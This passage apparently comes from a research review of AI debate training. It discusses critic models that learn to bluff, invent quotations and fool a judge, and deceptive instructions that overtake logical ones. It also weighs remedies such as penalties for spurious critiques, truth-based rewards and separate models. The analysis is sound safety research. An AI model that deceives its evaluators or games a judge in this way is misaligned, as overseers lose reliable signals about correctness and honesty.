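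A method can have a smaller gap between its accuracy on old and new questions just because it does worse on the old ones. If one method scores 90% on old questions and 70% on new ones, and another scores 75% and 70%, the second has a much smaller gap but is no better on new questions. Something like this happened here, because selection for truth often gave higher accuracy on the old questions than selection for winning. The more useful finding is that selection for winning frequently matched or exceeded selection for truth on the new questions. But some conditions used only three questions for selection and three for testing, so one unusual story could have a large effect on the results.

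The DeepMind experiments give another reason for caution, because there too debaters' performance against a judge carried over well to new problems, including their ability to fool it. Reedi and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy, so fooling the judge can't alone explain their result, but in one of their runs instructions from the deception family overtook the logical ones in the last two generations. They warn against using persuasion as the only objective because it can reward deceptive strategies.

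The result is evidence about which debating instructions carry over from some reading questions to others. It doesn't show that training a model's weights to persuade would improve its reasoning, or that an essay writer with no opponent would benefit.

### Changing the rules of the game

Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty for the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Nobody in these experiments has tried it. Suppose a bluff against a correct bus case wins 40% of the votes and an honest concession wins 10%. With a penalty of one point, bluffing still scores higher than conceding unless the proposer exposes at least 30% of bluffs. The critic has learned to fool the same judge who must decide whether the proposer has exposed a bluff. The proposer could also exploit the rule by calling every true objection spurious.

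A program could detect some bluffs. A check like the one Khan and colleagues used for stories would reject the quotations that Kenton's critics invented, but it wouldn't catch a critic that quotes the bus case accurately and then exaggerates a small fault.

Wells and colleagues also suggest that both debaters write their last statements at the same time. In the closest test, by Arnesen and colleagues, debaters wrote simultaneously in every turn. Training made the judge more accurate, but the study didn't compare simultaneous writing with taking turns, and both debaters defended an answer. In a game between a proposer and a critic, the critic could still save its real attack for the last statement, and the proposer would have to write its own without having seen that attack. So the rule would probably also have to forbid new objections in the last round.

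Kenton and colleagues tried a simpler alternative, giving the proposer the last word, but this helped only with the weakened judge. They also tried allowing draws, which might have let a critic accept a correct answer without losing, but preliminary runs did no better than the baseline.

Other changes removed the critic. Hacking developed faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it judged a single one, because it chose for reasons other than correctness. Making the proposer set out its work in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and the hacking eventually became more severe. Of all the changes researchers have tried, only the word limit clearly prevented critics from taking over.

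A more direct remedy is to reward the critic according to the share of votes that match the true verdict. If the bus case were correct and six of eight votes accepted it, the critic would earn 0.75 instead of 0.25, so it would gain by supporting a correct case and attacking a false one. Kenton and colleagues tested this in mathematics with a frozen proposer, using the answer key to set the reward, and found that the critic improved, but slowly.

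The critic learned to recognise mistakes reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for classifying solutions itself. Convincing the judge was harder, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because it seldom changed its verdict. This reward also needs a known answer for every training question, and developers turn to debate when they don't have one. They could train an honest critic on mathematics and then use it on persuasive writing, but these experiments don't show whether it would stay honest.

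### Good proposals from dishonest critics

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because after training a developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the game succeeds if the proposer learns to give correct answers, even if the critic lies.

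In Wells's experiment, proposals improved even while the judge was rejecting correct ones more often. In the DeepMind runs with a weakened judge, a critic instructed to mislead invented errors throughout training, yet the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as it did against an ordinary critic. In both cases, right answers presumably remained easier to defend than wrong ones.

Persuasive writing may not meet that condition. Suppose an honest bus case admits that its main survey covered only one city. The critic can attack that admission, and a harsh critique might reduce the case's share of votes to 30%. A misleading case that leaves out the limitation might keep 40%. Training would then favour the misleading case, even with an opponent present. The reviewers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested already marked papers down for hedging, and a critic that quoted every hedge as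 evidence of weakness could increase that penalty.

The proposer and critic also share one set of weights. Brown-Cohen and Kenton value debate chiefly because it might keep a model from learning bad habits in training that later spread to its other behaviour. But the same training rewards the model for bluffing whenever it plays the critic. Nobody has reported whether this makes the finished proposer less honest with ordinary users. Separate models would keep the critic's habits out of the proposer but would need twice the memory.

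Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the critic's behaviour doesn't inspire confidence, and they list dishonest later turns among the main problems to solve. They also want to extend debate to tasks without an answer key, and suggest that a more powerful judge that takes no part in training could stand in for one. Liu and colleagues evaluated their policies in much the same way, and their more powerful judge gave a very high score to a reply that declined to write the essay.
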